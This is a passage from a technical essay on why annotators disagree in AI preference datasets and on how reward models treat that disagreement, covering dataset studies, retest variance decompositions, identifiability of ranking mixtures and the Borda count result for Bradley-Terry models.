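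Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined disagreements between individual annotators in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has four votes per pair, drawn from a pool of 189 people. In HelpSteer2, roughly 1,000 US crowdworkers annotated about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored both answers in each pair from 1 to 5. The researchers released the individual votes for both datasets.

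They counted a pair as contested if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, and left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2 is contested. They also measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement was low in both datasets, at 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

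To find the causes, the researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check that the categories worked. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
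| Style: length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: how technical the answer is | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: what the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: one answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

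Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators had to choose between a 356-word response and a 53-word one. Aesthetic taste is another cause. When a user asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", annotators had to choose between two nonsense poems.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that individual taste causes most disagreements, and that more than 75% involve factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Some of these are not preference diversity in the sense defined above. An unclear prompt, for example, can divide people who want the same thing. When someone asked the model to impersonate PostgreSQL, a database program, one answer described the program's strengths and the other displayed its command prompt and waited for input. The error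 category depends largely on annotators' expertise, since it covers mistakes that some of them overlooked or took less seriously.

The percentages also rest on the researchers' interpretation. They collected no new judgements from annotators, and their agreement about the full set of causes was only moderate (a kappa of about 0.6). Two answers usually differ in length, so length can often be named as a cause. None of the categories covers inattentive annotators, and the researchers might easily have attributed their votes to style.

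The strength of annotators' votes is better evidence of diversity in what people want than disagreement alone. On 74 of 500 MultiPref test pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. Near-indifference does not explain these disagreements well.

### How reward models scored the contested pairs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model by Meta. They trained one version on the majority label for each pair and another on every individual vote. For each test pair they recorded the probability that the reward model gave to the answer it scored higher. These are the averages for MultiPref:

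| Test pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every vote |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Contested | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 |

The reward model gives contested pairs almost the same probabilities as agreed ones, whereas contested pairs would be closer to 0.5 if the scores reflected opinion. Training on every vote lowered the probabilities for all kinds of pairs, which made the model less confident overall but no better at distinguishing contested pairs from agreed ones. Results on HelpSteer2 were similar, with average probabilities of 0.75 for agreed pairs and 0.72 for contested ones after training on majority labels.

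The researchers also tested whether a small gap between two scores could identify the strongly contested pairs. They measured this with AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed one. The Bradley-Terry models scored 0.44 to 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, while reward models that predict a spread of scores reached up to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

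Language models used as judges had the same problem. With a widely used judging prompt, the judge named a winner on 74% of MultiPref's contested pairs and 73% of its agreed ones. The researchers then looked for contested prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on such a judge. Of the 50 prompts their reward model rated most divisive, 21 involved a dispute over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always preferred the complying answer. In six other cases, a model asked the user to clarify an unclear prompt, and the judge preferred the competing answer in five of them.

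### Datasets that record who answered

Studying diversity takes both annotator identities and several people's judgements of the same answers. Datasets differ in how much of each they offer.

| Dataset | People | Where they come from | Size | People per prompt or pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 countries | 68,371 ratings | One |
| MultiPref | 189 | English speakers, recruited online | 10,461 comparisons | Four |
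| HelpSteer3 | More than 6,400 | 77 countries and regions | 40,476 comparisons | Three to five |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | 233,319 comparisons | At least ten on 2,582 prompts |

PRISM has the most detailed participant profiles. Participants first described their background, their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. Each then held about six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial where they lived. They rated answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and PRISM stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100.

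Participants in the survey by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed more about how important it is for an AI to match their own values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

PRISM is less useful for comparing people's choices, because participants wrote their own prompts and so rarely judged the same answers. If one person gives higher ratings than another, it may be because their topics differed. All the participants spoke English, and a larger share of them were white, Western and educated than of the world's population.

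MultiPref allows direct comparisons, and its annotators judged about 225 pairs each on average, which is enough to look for consistent tastes.

HelpSteer3 has far more annotators, many of them specialists with a relevant degree for science questions or work experience for code. Reward models that NVIDIA trained on it reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of chat, safety, mathematics and code, about ten points above the previous best. Filtering out disagreement evidently didn't prevent good results on a test that counts one answer in each pair as correct. The filtering didn't remove all the disagreement, since *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists HelpSteer3 among the datasets in which a substantial share of comparisons have split votes.

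In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced Meta's Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that the answers people choose between can hide differences in what they want. They give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, nobody can choose a religious one, and the preference data won't show the difference.

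The researchers tested how often this happens using two scales from research on values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. When they drew four answers independently from the same model, the set included a traditional answer 15% of the time on average, and one that stressed security 30% of the time. When they asked the model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

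They then trained models on PRISM's prompts to favour one set of values, using a language model to choose the winning answers. Models trained on PRISM's original answers beat their starting versions about as often as chance would predict, while those trained on the more varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time. Because a language model made the choices, the experiment shows what models could learn from a preference history but doesn't measure what people want.

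When the candidate answers are too alike, scarcity hides diversity, and the resulting record looks like consensus.

For Community Alignment, the researchers had a model write three varied answers to each opening prompt and added a fourth, ordinary answer. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, and 66% of Community Alignment's comparisons are in languages other than English.

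### Could it be mostly carelessness?

Crowdworkers may hurry, and a careless label looks the same in the data as a minority opinion. If carelessness caused most of the disagreement among them, developers would be right to treat the minority vote as noise.

People are inconsistent. In PRISM-X, 530 of the original participants talked with four models side by side, rated each conversation and ranked the four models. The highest-rated model also ranked first only 68.8% of the time, although people gave both judgements in the same sitting. Guessing would give 25%. Some of the mismatches probably occurred because participants liked some models about equally.

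Random clicking can also look like diversity. Before building their dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between answers that expressed different values. The researchers averaged each person's choices on two scales from 0 to 1. Most people's averages were near the middle, but a substantial number in every country were clearly on one side or the other.

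However, each person's average covers only about seven choices, or fewer if they often picked the neutral default answer. Someone who clicked at random would typically end up 0.15 to 0.18 away from the middle. Part of the spread would therefore appear even if nobody had any preference, so the spread is probably larger than the real differences between people.

Wang and colleagues report high agreement among HelpSteer3's annotators, with a weighted kappa of 0.89. They credit strict recruitment and quality control, along with the removal of outlying scores and contested pairs, but the removal could account for most of the figure. If three annotators scored every pair completely at random, about 28% of the pairs would pass the filter, and the remaining scores would have a kappa of about 0.83. The share of pairs that NVIDIA discarded would be better evidence of how much the annotators agreed.

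The spread of answers in PRISM's survey is harder to explain by carelessness. If one participant in ten had placed the slider at random and everyone else had chosen 90, the average would be 86 and the standard deviation 15, about what Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues found for accuracy, fluency and helpfulness. So at most about a tenth of participants can have answered those questions at random, far too few to produce the much wider spread on whether an AI should match their values. Some people may have understood that question differently. Carelessness could also be more common in preference data, because comparing two long texts takes more effort than answering a survey.

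Almost two years after describing what they wanted in 2023, 92% of the participants who returned for PRISM-X agreed that their descriptions still reflected their preferences. This is weaker evidence of stable preferences than it sounds, because people readily endorse their own words, and many of the descriptions mention things that nearly everyone wants, such as accuracy.

Carelessness clearly contributes, but it is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement among people who answer other questions consistently, especially since people on both sides often hold strong views. Nobody can work out its exact share from these datasets. Measuring it directly would require asking the same people to judge the same pairs again some weeks later. PRISM-X brought back the same people, but they wrote new prompts and judged new answers.

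## Telling scarcity and diversity apart in a preference history

Four people compare the two bakery answers. Two choose the blunt one (A) and two choose the gentle one (B). At least three situations could produce this record:

- Indifference: nobody minds which answer they get, so each person picks A half the time.
- Two camps: half the population always chooses A, and the other half always chooses B.
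- A shared preference: everyone prefers A, but slips and hasty reading mean that they choose it only 80% of the time. The developer happened to catch two votes for B.

An even split of four votes has a probability of 37.5% if users are indifferent, 37.5% if they form two camps and 15% if they share a preference. If a developer thought all three explanations equally likely before the vote, a shared preference would still have a probability of about 17% afterwards. Four votes therefore can't rule out any of the explanations, although each calls for a different model. If users are indifferent, either answer will do; if they form two camps, either answer disappoints half of them; and if they share a preference, the model should learn to give A.

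### Data that separates the three

The table shows what a developer should expect in each situation after collecting more data, if people choose between A and B based on tone.

| Further data | Indifference | Two camps | Shared preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes from 100 new people on the same pair | About 50 for A | About 50 for A | About 80 for A |
| Annotator identities for votes already collected on other pairs | A person's vote here doesn't predict their other votes | People who chose A here chose blunt answers elsewhere | Most votes elsewhere are for blunt answers, whoever cast them |
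| The same four people asked again about the same pair | On average, two change their answer | Nobody changes | Those who chose B mostly switch to A |
| The same people asked about new prompts, each with a blunt and a gentle answer | Each person chooses a mixture | Each person keeps to one style | Most people choose the blunt answer most of the time |

Votes from new people quickly reveal a shared preference, because in 100 votes, chance alone would rarely move either count more than 10 away from 50. But no number of new voters can distinguish a population where everyone is indifferent from one split into two equal camps with opposite preferences. If each vote comes from a different, randomly chosen person, it is a fair coin toss in both cases, so any sequence of votes is equally probable in both.

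Asking the same people again separates indifference from two camps. If the four people belong to two camps, they all repeat their answers, which would happen only one time in 16 if they were indifferent.

In a retest this small, a shared preference for A is easy to mistake for indifference. The two people who chose A will probably choose it again and the two who chose B will probably switch, so on average two of the four change their answer, as they would under indifference. But with a shared preference, most of the changes are from B to A, and A's expected votes rise from 2 to 3.2.

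A column of annotator identities helps only if people have voted on several pairs. If each person voted once, every row has a different name and the column doesn't link any votes to each other.

With new prompts, nobody can repeat an answer from memory, but the developer has to guess what divides the camps. Answer A, for example, is both shorter and blunter. If the camps really differ about length, new pairs of equal length would show no pattern, and the developer might wrongly conclude that there are no camps.

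### Variation within and between people

Let p be one person's own chance of choosing A, and let y be 1 for a vote for A and 0 for a vote for B. The variance of a vote from a randomly chosen person has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=E[p(1-p)]+\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The average and the variance on the right are taken across people. E[p(1−p)] is the variation within people, meaning how much a typical person's answer would vary from one occasion to the next. Var(p) is the variation between people.

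With one vote per person, we can measure only the sum of the variation within people and the variation between people. Let m be the average of p, each person's probability of choosing A, so that m is A's share of the vote. The variation within people is m − E[p²] and the variation between people is E[p²] − m², so their sum is m − m². The votes determine m but not E[p²], which we would need to calculate either part separately.

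Repeated questions supply the missing quantity. Two different people agree with probability 1 − 2m(1−m), while one person agrees with their own earlier answer with probability 1 − 2E[p(1−p)], averaged over people. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(p)=\frac{\text{agreement with oneself}-\text{agreement between people}}{2}$$

| Population | Within people | Between people | Agreement between people | Agreement with oneself |
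|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 0.25 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Two firm camps | 0 | 0.25 | 50% | 100% |
| Two camps, each choosing its own style 80% of the time | 0.16 | 0.09 | 50% | 68% |
| Shared preference, everyone choosing A 80% of the time | 0.16 | 0 | 68% | 68% |

The workshop paper *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves this relation without assuming that people's choices follow Bradley-Terry or any other formula. It codes votes as +1 and −1, so its measure of lasting disagreement is four times Var(p).

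The relation also holds for averages over many pairs, which is probably how a developer would use it. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to an average variance of (1 − 0.73)/2 = 0.135. If members of a similar team matched their own earlier answers 85% of the time, the variation between people would be (0.85 − 0.73)/2 = 0.06, or 44% of the total. If they matched their own answers only 75% of the time, it would be 0.01, or 7%. A developer who knew only the 73% agreement rate could not tell these two cases apart.

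A similar calculation works with new prompts. Suppose ten prompts each offer a blunt and a gentle answer, and each person has the same probability p of choosing the blunt one on all ten. Across people, the number of blunt choices has a variance of 10E[p(1−p)] + 100Var(p), which is 2.5 under indifference and 25 with two equal, firm camps. Under indifference, about nine people in ten would make between three and seven blunt choices, while with two firm camps everyone would make either none or ten.

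### What can go wrong with a retest

The calculation assumes that a person's second answer depends on their p but not on their first answer. Saravanan and colleagues state this assumption and tested their results only on synthetic data, where it holds by design.

Real people can remember their first answer and repeat it. If nobody has a preference but 40% of people do this, self-agreement rises from 50% to 70%, and the formula gives a Var(p) of 0.10 when the true value is zero.

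People also change their minds, which has the opposite effect to memory. If there are two firm camps and 15% of people switch sides between the tests, people's agreement with their own earlier answers falls to 85% and the estimate of Var(p) falls from 0.25 to 0.175. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible estimate doesn't rule out either one.

With a longer gap between tests, people are more likely to forget their first answers, but their views also have more time to change. A developer could retest one group after a day, another after a month and a third after six months. If agreement falls at first and then levels off, that would suggest fading memory, while a steady fall would suggest changing views.

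Screen layout also affects how consistent a person appears on a retest. Someone who always clicks the left-hand answer will agree with themselves every time if the answers stay on the same sides, and contradict themselves every time if the developer swaps them.

Even a perfect retest detects all lasting differences between annotators, including some that aren't preferences. An annotator who reads "mole" as the animal will probably read it that way next month, and one who missed the dangerous dose will probably miss it again. Saravanan and colleagues say their own measure can also pick up lasting differences in how people interpret a task or grade answers. To find out whether people want different things, the developer would have to clarify the prompt or point out the error and then ask again.

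A retest also doesn't separate indifference from carelessness, since both put p near 0.5. A "no preference" button can help, because indifferent people have a reason to press it and careless people mostly don't.

### How much one vote per person leaves open

Saravanan and colleagues worked out exactly which populations fit a given split when votes are anonymous and people have to choose. They assume that someone with no preference tosses a fair coin. Let μ be A's share of the vote minus B's, and let α be the share of responses that would have been "no preference" if the form had allowed it. Any combination of α and Var(p) is possible as long as

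$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad 4\,\mathrm{Var}(p)\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

If a whole population splits 60–40 on the bakery answers, μ is 0.2. Up to 80% of the responses could then be hidden ties, and Var(p) could be anything from 0 to 0.24. These three populations all produce the same votes:

| Population | Hidden ties | Var(p) | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 0% | 0.24 | 100% |
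| 20% always choose A, 80% have no preference | 80% | 0.04 | 60% |
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 0% | 0 | 52% |

In the population with 80% hidden ties, B wins 40% of the vote although nobody prefers it.

Saravanan and colleagues show that any test for distinguishing two such populations from anonymous forced choices will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however many votes it uses.

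Repeats determine Var(p), and a "no preference" button determines α. A simulation compared populations with mostly noise, with lasting differences and with many hidden ties, matched so that their anonymous votes looked the same. A rule that used only 512 single votes per pair did little better than guessing at telling them apart. With repeats added, the rule identified the populations with lasting differences but still confused hidden ties with the others. With the button instead, it identified hidden ties but couldn't separate noise from lasting differences. It identified all three reliably only when it had both repeats and the button.

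The simulations used at most 64 repeats per pair, which is encouraging, but the paper's guarantee requires far more. With the simulation's cut-offs, being 95% sure of classifying a single pair correctly would take about 9,000 repeats and 36,000 single votes. The guarantee covers the worst case, so most cases would need far fewer. Still, few developers could collect enough votes to classify every pair, and they would do better to pool repeats over many pairs and estimate an average.

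### What rankings and annotator identity add

Anonymous data can sometimes reveal groups when there are more than two answers to the same prompt. Suppose half of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. But if people submit whole rankings, only two of the six possible orders appear, whereas indifferent people would produce each order about one time in six.

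Rankings help because they link comparisons from the same person. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, point out that a ranking of n answers contains n − 1 neighbouring comparisons from one person. Two anonymous votes on different pairs, however, may come from different groups.

Short rankings can still be ambiguous. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) studies populations of several groups, each with its own tastes. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. Each answer has a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. A person picks the top answer with a probability equal to its weight, then repeatedly picks the next from those that remain, in proportion to their weights, until all are ranked.

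A mixture of groups is identifiable if only one set of groups and group sizes could have produced the rankings. Zhao and colleagues prove that a mixture of k groups is not identifiable in general when there are 2k − 1 answers or fewer. For two groups, that means three answers or fewer. Their proof includes a recipe for building examples, and these two populations follow it:

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
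|---|---|---|
| A minority is keen on A | 70% of people, who rank A first 30% of the time | 30% of people, who rank A first 70% of the time |
| A minority dislikes A | 80% of people, who rank A first 50% of the time | 20% of people, who rank A first 10% of the time |

Everyone in both populations considers B and C equally good. The larger group makes up 69.6% of one population and 80.4% of the other. In both populations, A comes first in 42% of rankings, second in 30% and third in 28%. Each full ranking is also as common in one population as in the other, so a developer could not tell from any number of rankings whether the minority likes or dislikes A.

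Zhao and colleagues prove that two groups are always identifiable from rankings of four or more answers. They conjecture that 2k answers are enough for k groups, but they do not prove this for more than two.

They also prove a weaker result that covers many more groups. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains the difference between the two standards. Strict identifiability requires a unique solution for every possible set of parameters, apart from renaming the groups. Generic identifiability allows exceptions, as long as they have zero volume among all the possibilities. For m answers, with m at least 6, rankings generically identify k groups if

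$$k\le\left\lfloor\frac{m-2}{2}\right\rfloor!$$

This allows 2 groups for six answers, 6 groups for eight, and 24 for ten.

At least one earlier published analysis does not meet these conditions. It fitted four voting blocs to an Irish election in which voters ranked five candidates. Zhao and colleagues note that four blocs are too many for strict identifiability with five candidates, and that their generic result requires at least six candidates. A different set of blocs might therefore explain the same ballots equally well.

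Anonymous pairwise votes carry less information than rankings, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove that two groups, each following Bradley-Terry, are generically identifiable from such votes on at least five answers. Five answers form ten pairs, which give ten vote shares for nine unknowns: four score differences for each group and the size of one group. Four answers give only six vote shares for seven unknowns. Because equations of this kind can have several solutions even when there are more vote shares than unknowns, the researchers used algebraic geometry and checked one case by computer.

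This doesn't contradict the result of Saravanan and colleagues, who consider a single pair and assume nothing about how people in a group choose. The result for five answers assumes that there are exactly two groups, that both follow Bradley-Terry, and that the developer knows the exact vote share of every pair. A preference history with one label per pair has far too little data to determine those vote shares.

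It also has an exception when the two camps are equally large and have exactly opposite scores. Every pair then splits 50–50 whatever the scores are, so anonymous pairwise votes look like indifference for any number of answers. If the camps are almost equal and almost opposite, the vote shares differ only slightly from 50%, and detecting the camps would take a great many votes.

Recording annotator identity avoids much of this problem, because it links several votes from the same person without asking for a full ranking. According to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, one established technique for separating groups needs at least three comparisons from the same type of user. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly concludes that two-way choices can be insufficient for direct preference optimization when groups differ in ways the dataset doesn't record, which is a reason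 to collect three-way or otherwise richer feedback.

Knowing who made each choice still doesn't show how much each camp cares. In the college chatbot example, 80% of users would rather not read about the Pell Grant and 20% benefit from it. Suppose each of the 80% loses one point by reading about the grant. If each of the others gains ten points, mentioning the grant adds an average of 1.2 points per user. If they gain only two, it subtracts an average of 0.4. The votes are the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by their average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Names and repeated questions would show that there are two firm camps, but when people always choose the same way, their choices don't show how strong their preference is.

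### What an ensemble can measure

Reward model ensembles offer another way to divide uncertainty, but here p varies between reward models instead of between people. Each member gives its own probability that A wins. *RewardUQ* sets out the usual decomposition, in which θ stands for the parameters of one reward model:

$$H(y)=E_\theta[H(y\mid\theta)]+I(y;\theta)$$

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The expected entropy, E[H(y|θ)], measures how unsure the members are on average and estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information, I(y;θ), measures how much we would learn about the vote by finding out which member is right, and estimates epistemic uncertainty.

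If every member gives A a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If half the members give A a probability of 0.05 and half give it 0.95, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit. But each member's prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the other 0.71 bits are epistemic.

*RewardUQ* also gives the decomposition in terms of variance. For the divided ensemble, the average variance within members is 0.0475 and the variance between them is 0.2025, so 81% of the total is epistemic, compared with 71% when measured by entropy. Because the percentage depends on the measure, the measure needs to be reported with it.

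After many votes, a good ensemble will predict 0.5 and report 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty whether voters are indifferent or evenly split into two opposing camps. Its members have no data on who cast each vote, so comparing their predictions can't show whether the same people would vote the same way again. After only a few votes, disagreement between members can be a sign that more votes might reveal a shared preference.

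This warning fails when the members agree only because they started alike. They can all predict a probability of 0.5 for a pair unlike any that people compared, and the decomposition then counts the full bit of uncertainty as aleatoric.

We can put scarcity and both kinds of variation among voters into a single formula for the next vote by a new person:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\mathrm{Var}(m)+E[\mathrm{Var}(p)]+E[p(1-p)]$$

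Var(m) is the developer's uncertainty about A's share in the whole population, Var(p) is the variation between people, and p(1−p) is the variation within each person. The last two terms are averages over everything the developer still considers possible.

With the uniform prior from the earlier calculations, Var(m) is 0.036 out of a total variance of 0.25 after a two–two vote, and 0.00025 after a 500–500 vote. More anonymous votes can therefore remove the 0.036. The other 0.214 is divided between the two remaining terms, and we can only determine how with data that links votes to people.

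### Is diversity irreducible?

Some researchers class diversity as aleatoric uncertainty, which Dorka (2024) defines in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* as randomness that cannot be reduced. He offers his model of it as a way to capture diverse values. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, use the term both for differences between people and for one person's changes of mood or context. In this usage, uncertainty is aleatoric whether people are split into two firm camps or are all completely indifferent.

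This is correct for a reward model that doesn't know who voted. For such a model, the variance is always 0.25 when voters split into two equal camps.

A reward model can also take information about the annotator as an input. Liu, Shi and Sun describe one such model:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-v^{\top}\Theta\,(\phi(A)-\phi(B))\right)}$$

Here v is a list of numbers describing the annotator, φ turns a prompt and an answer into an embedding, and Θ is a matrix that the model learns. The gap between two answers can now be positive for one person and negative for another. If v identifies the annotator's camp, the variance of a vote falls from 0.25 to zero, but if annotators are indifferent between the answers, it stays at 0.25 whatever v contains.

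We can also measure this in bits by replacing the reward models in the entropy formula with people. Knowing who voted removes 1 bit of uncertainty if each of two camps always chooses its own style, 0.28 bits if each does so 80% of the time, and none if everyone is indifferent. The rest of the uncertainty would remain even if the developer knew each person's p exactly.

When a new user arrives, the personalised model may have no data on which camp they belong to. Its prediction of their vote then has a variance of 0.25, the same as the model without annotator information. That variance is aleatoric for the model without annotator information, but epistemic for the personalised model, because a single answer from the user would show which camp they belong to.

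Critics could take this as a reason to drop the distinction. If adding a column to a dataset turns aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, the terms describe the dataset rather than the people. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* supports the premise, since it finds the distinction clear only within a given model of the situation. Critics could also object on practical grounds, since Lou and colleagues concede that the two are usually hard to tell apart and propose filtering out answers with high uncertainty from either source.

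A defender can accept the premise and still find the distinction between scarcity and diversity useful, because developers have to decide whether to pay for more rows of the same kind or for a new kind of column. More rows reduce only the epistemic part of the uncertainty, so a developer who mistakes two camps for scarce data could buy thousands of votes and still have a 50–50 split. This defence is persuasive as long as people say which columns they have in mind, but it doesn't support the unqualified claim that diversity is irreducible.

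More information might also reduce the variation within each person's preferences. Someone may prefer gentle advice after a bad day at work, and a model that knew about the day could predict this. No dataset can rule out the possibility that another variable would explain some of its remaining variation.

Adding identity also leaves less data for each estimate. A thousand votes from a thousand people measure A's share of the vote well, but they include only one vote from each person, which is too little for a model that has to learn what each of them wants. Liu, Shi and Sun regard the choice of what to estimate as the central statistical problem. The target could be an average, the preferences of a subgroup or of each individual, or a compromise that is robust to differences between people, and it isn't clear when sparse and conflicting comparisons are enough to determine each of these.

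### Where a reward model puts the randomness

*RewardUQ* assumes that each answer has one fixed true reward r. A vote between two answers is then a Bernoulli draw, with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry model. This draw is the only source of randomness in the labels, so any uncertainty about r is epistemic and should disappear with enough data. If people split into two equal camps and there are plenty of votes, an ideal model of this kind would report a reward gap of zero between the answers, with a very narrow range around it. The narrow range would mean that the model has estimated the split precisely, but a reader could easily mistake it for a sign that people agree.

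Lou and colleagues put some of the randomness in the reward instead. In *RewardUQ*'s account of this approach, the reward of each answer is itself a random draw from a normal distribution:

$$R(A)\sim\mathcal N\left(r(A),s(A)^2\right),\qquad R(B)\sim\mathcal N\left(r(B),s(B)^2\right)$$

The vote then follows Bradley-Terry with R(A) and R(B) as the scores. This is equivalent to adding a normal error with variance s(A)² + s(B)² to the gap between the average rewards, which moves the probability of a vote for A towards 50%. Without any spread, a gap of 2 gives A a probability of 88%. If both answers have an s of 2, the probability falls to about 73%, the same as for a gap of 1 without spread. The vote share on one pair therefore can't distinguish a large gap with spread from a smaller gap without it.

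An even split is the worst case, because a gap of zero gives 50% for every value of s. The mean-and-variance model that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose has the same problem. Its loss for a vote for A is

$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{d}{S}\right)$$

Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, d is A's mean score minus B's, and S² is the sum of the two answers' variances. When the two means are equal, the loss is log 2 whatever the spreads are, so an evenly split pair gives the model no information about the spreads, and it has to learn them from other comparisons. An answer with a large spread wins unusually often against much better answers and loses unusually often to much worse ones. The model can detect this only if people have compared the answer, or others like it, with many different answers.

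Siththaranjan and colleagues designed their distribution to represent hidden context rather than a lack of data. Hidden context includes one person's passing errors as well as lasting differences between people, so a large spread isn't evidence that people fall into groups with different preferences, even when the model has estimated the spread well.

The estimate can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to people. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that variation in answer length can affect a fitted scale even when normalised reward differences and preference strength stay the same. The paper also doesn't treat the scale as a measure of annotation noise, because disagreement can come from unclear tasks or legitimate differences.

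Lou and colleagues trained their model on HelpSteer2's scores for separate qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness. If those scores are averages over several annotators, as in the dataset's first release, averaging had already removed much of the difference between people. The spread the model learned would then mostly reflect how well it could predict an average score.

Even when responses are anonymous, individual ratings can sometimes distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one where votes cannot. On a scale from 1 to 5, two camps might give the blunt bakery answer many fives and many ones, while indifferent people might give it threes. Dorka trains his model on ratings and lets it learn a distribution with more than one peak.

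But two peaks can have other causes. Careless people may rate at random and use both ends of the scale, and people use scales differently. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of one user who rates three films 1, 4 and 7 out of 10 and another who rates them 7, 8 and 9. Both users put the films in the same order, but their ratings of the first film are six points apart.

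## What reward models do with disagreement

The standard reward model gives each answer one score and treats every vote for the lower-scoring answer as random noise. If people compare only two answers, the one that most of them prefer gets the higher score. With three or more answers, each score depends on all of that answer's comparisons, and an answer that wins a majority against each of the others can still get only the second-highest score.

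### Average win rates decide the ranking

The Borda count theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues explains how this happens. In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. For pairwise votes, it is an answer's average win rate:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_b p(a,b)$$

Here n is the number of answers and p(a,b) is the share of people who choose a over b. An answer's comparison with itself counts as one half. By the theorem, the Bradley-Terry model gives one answer a higher score than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

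The theorem assumes the developer has unlimited votes, compares every pair of answers equally often, and can set each answer's score independently. The loss must also have a lowest point, which a small penalty on large scores guarantees.

The proof uses the way votes push scores up and down during training. Writing s(a) for the score of answer a, the pushes on a cancel when its predicted wins equal its actual wins:

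$$\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(s(a)-s(b)))}=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

We then add one half to both sides to count the answer's comparison with itself. The left side becomes the number of wins the model predicts against the full set of answers, which rises with the score. The right side becomes n times the Borda count. So an answer with a higher Borda count always has a higher score. A penalty on large scores adds a term that also rises with the score, so the order stays the same.

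Suppose the bakery prompt has a third answer, C, which only lists questions to think over. The blunt answer (A) is ranked first, the gentle one (B) second and C third by 60% of people. The other 40% rank B first, C second and A third.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Sum of win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B (gentle) | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
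| C (questions) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A is most people's first choice and beats both B and C 60–40, but the model ranks B first because B has the highest sum of win rates. B's fitted score is 0.30 above A's and 1.55 above C's, so the model predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, when 60% actually choose A.

A would come first if C were left out, even though C is nobody's first choice. The ranking therefore depends partly on which answers the developer includes in the comparisons.

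"The majority wins" is still roughly true. An answer that loses a majority vote against every rival can't come first, because its Borda count is below one half and the average over all answers is one half.

The theorem's assumptions hold only loosely in practice. People compare only a few answers per prompt, some pairs get more votes than others, and the reward model's shared parameters make the scores depend on one another. The theorem is a guide to how real reward models behave, but it doesn't predict their exact rankings.

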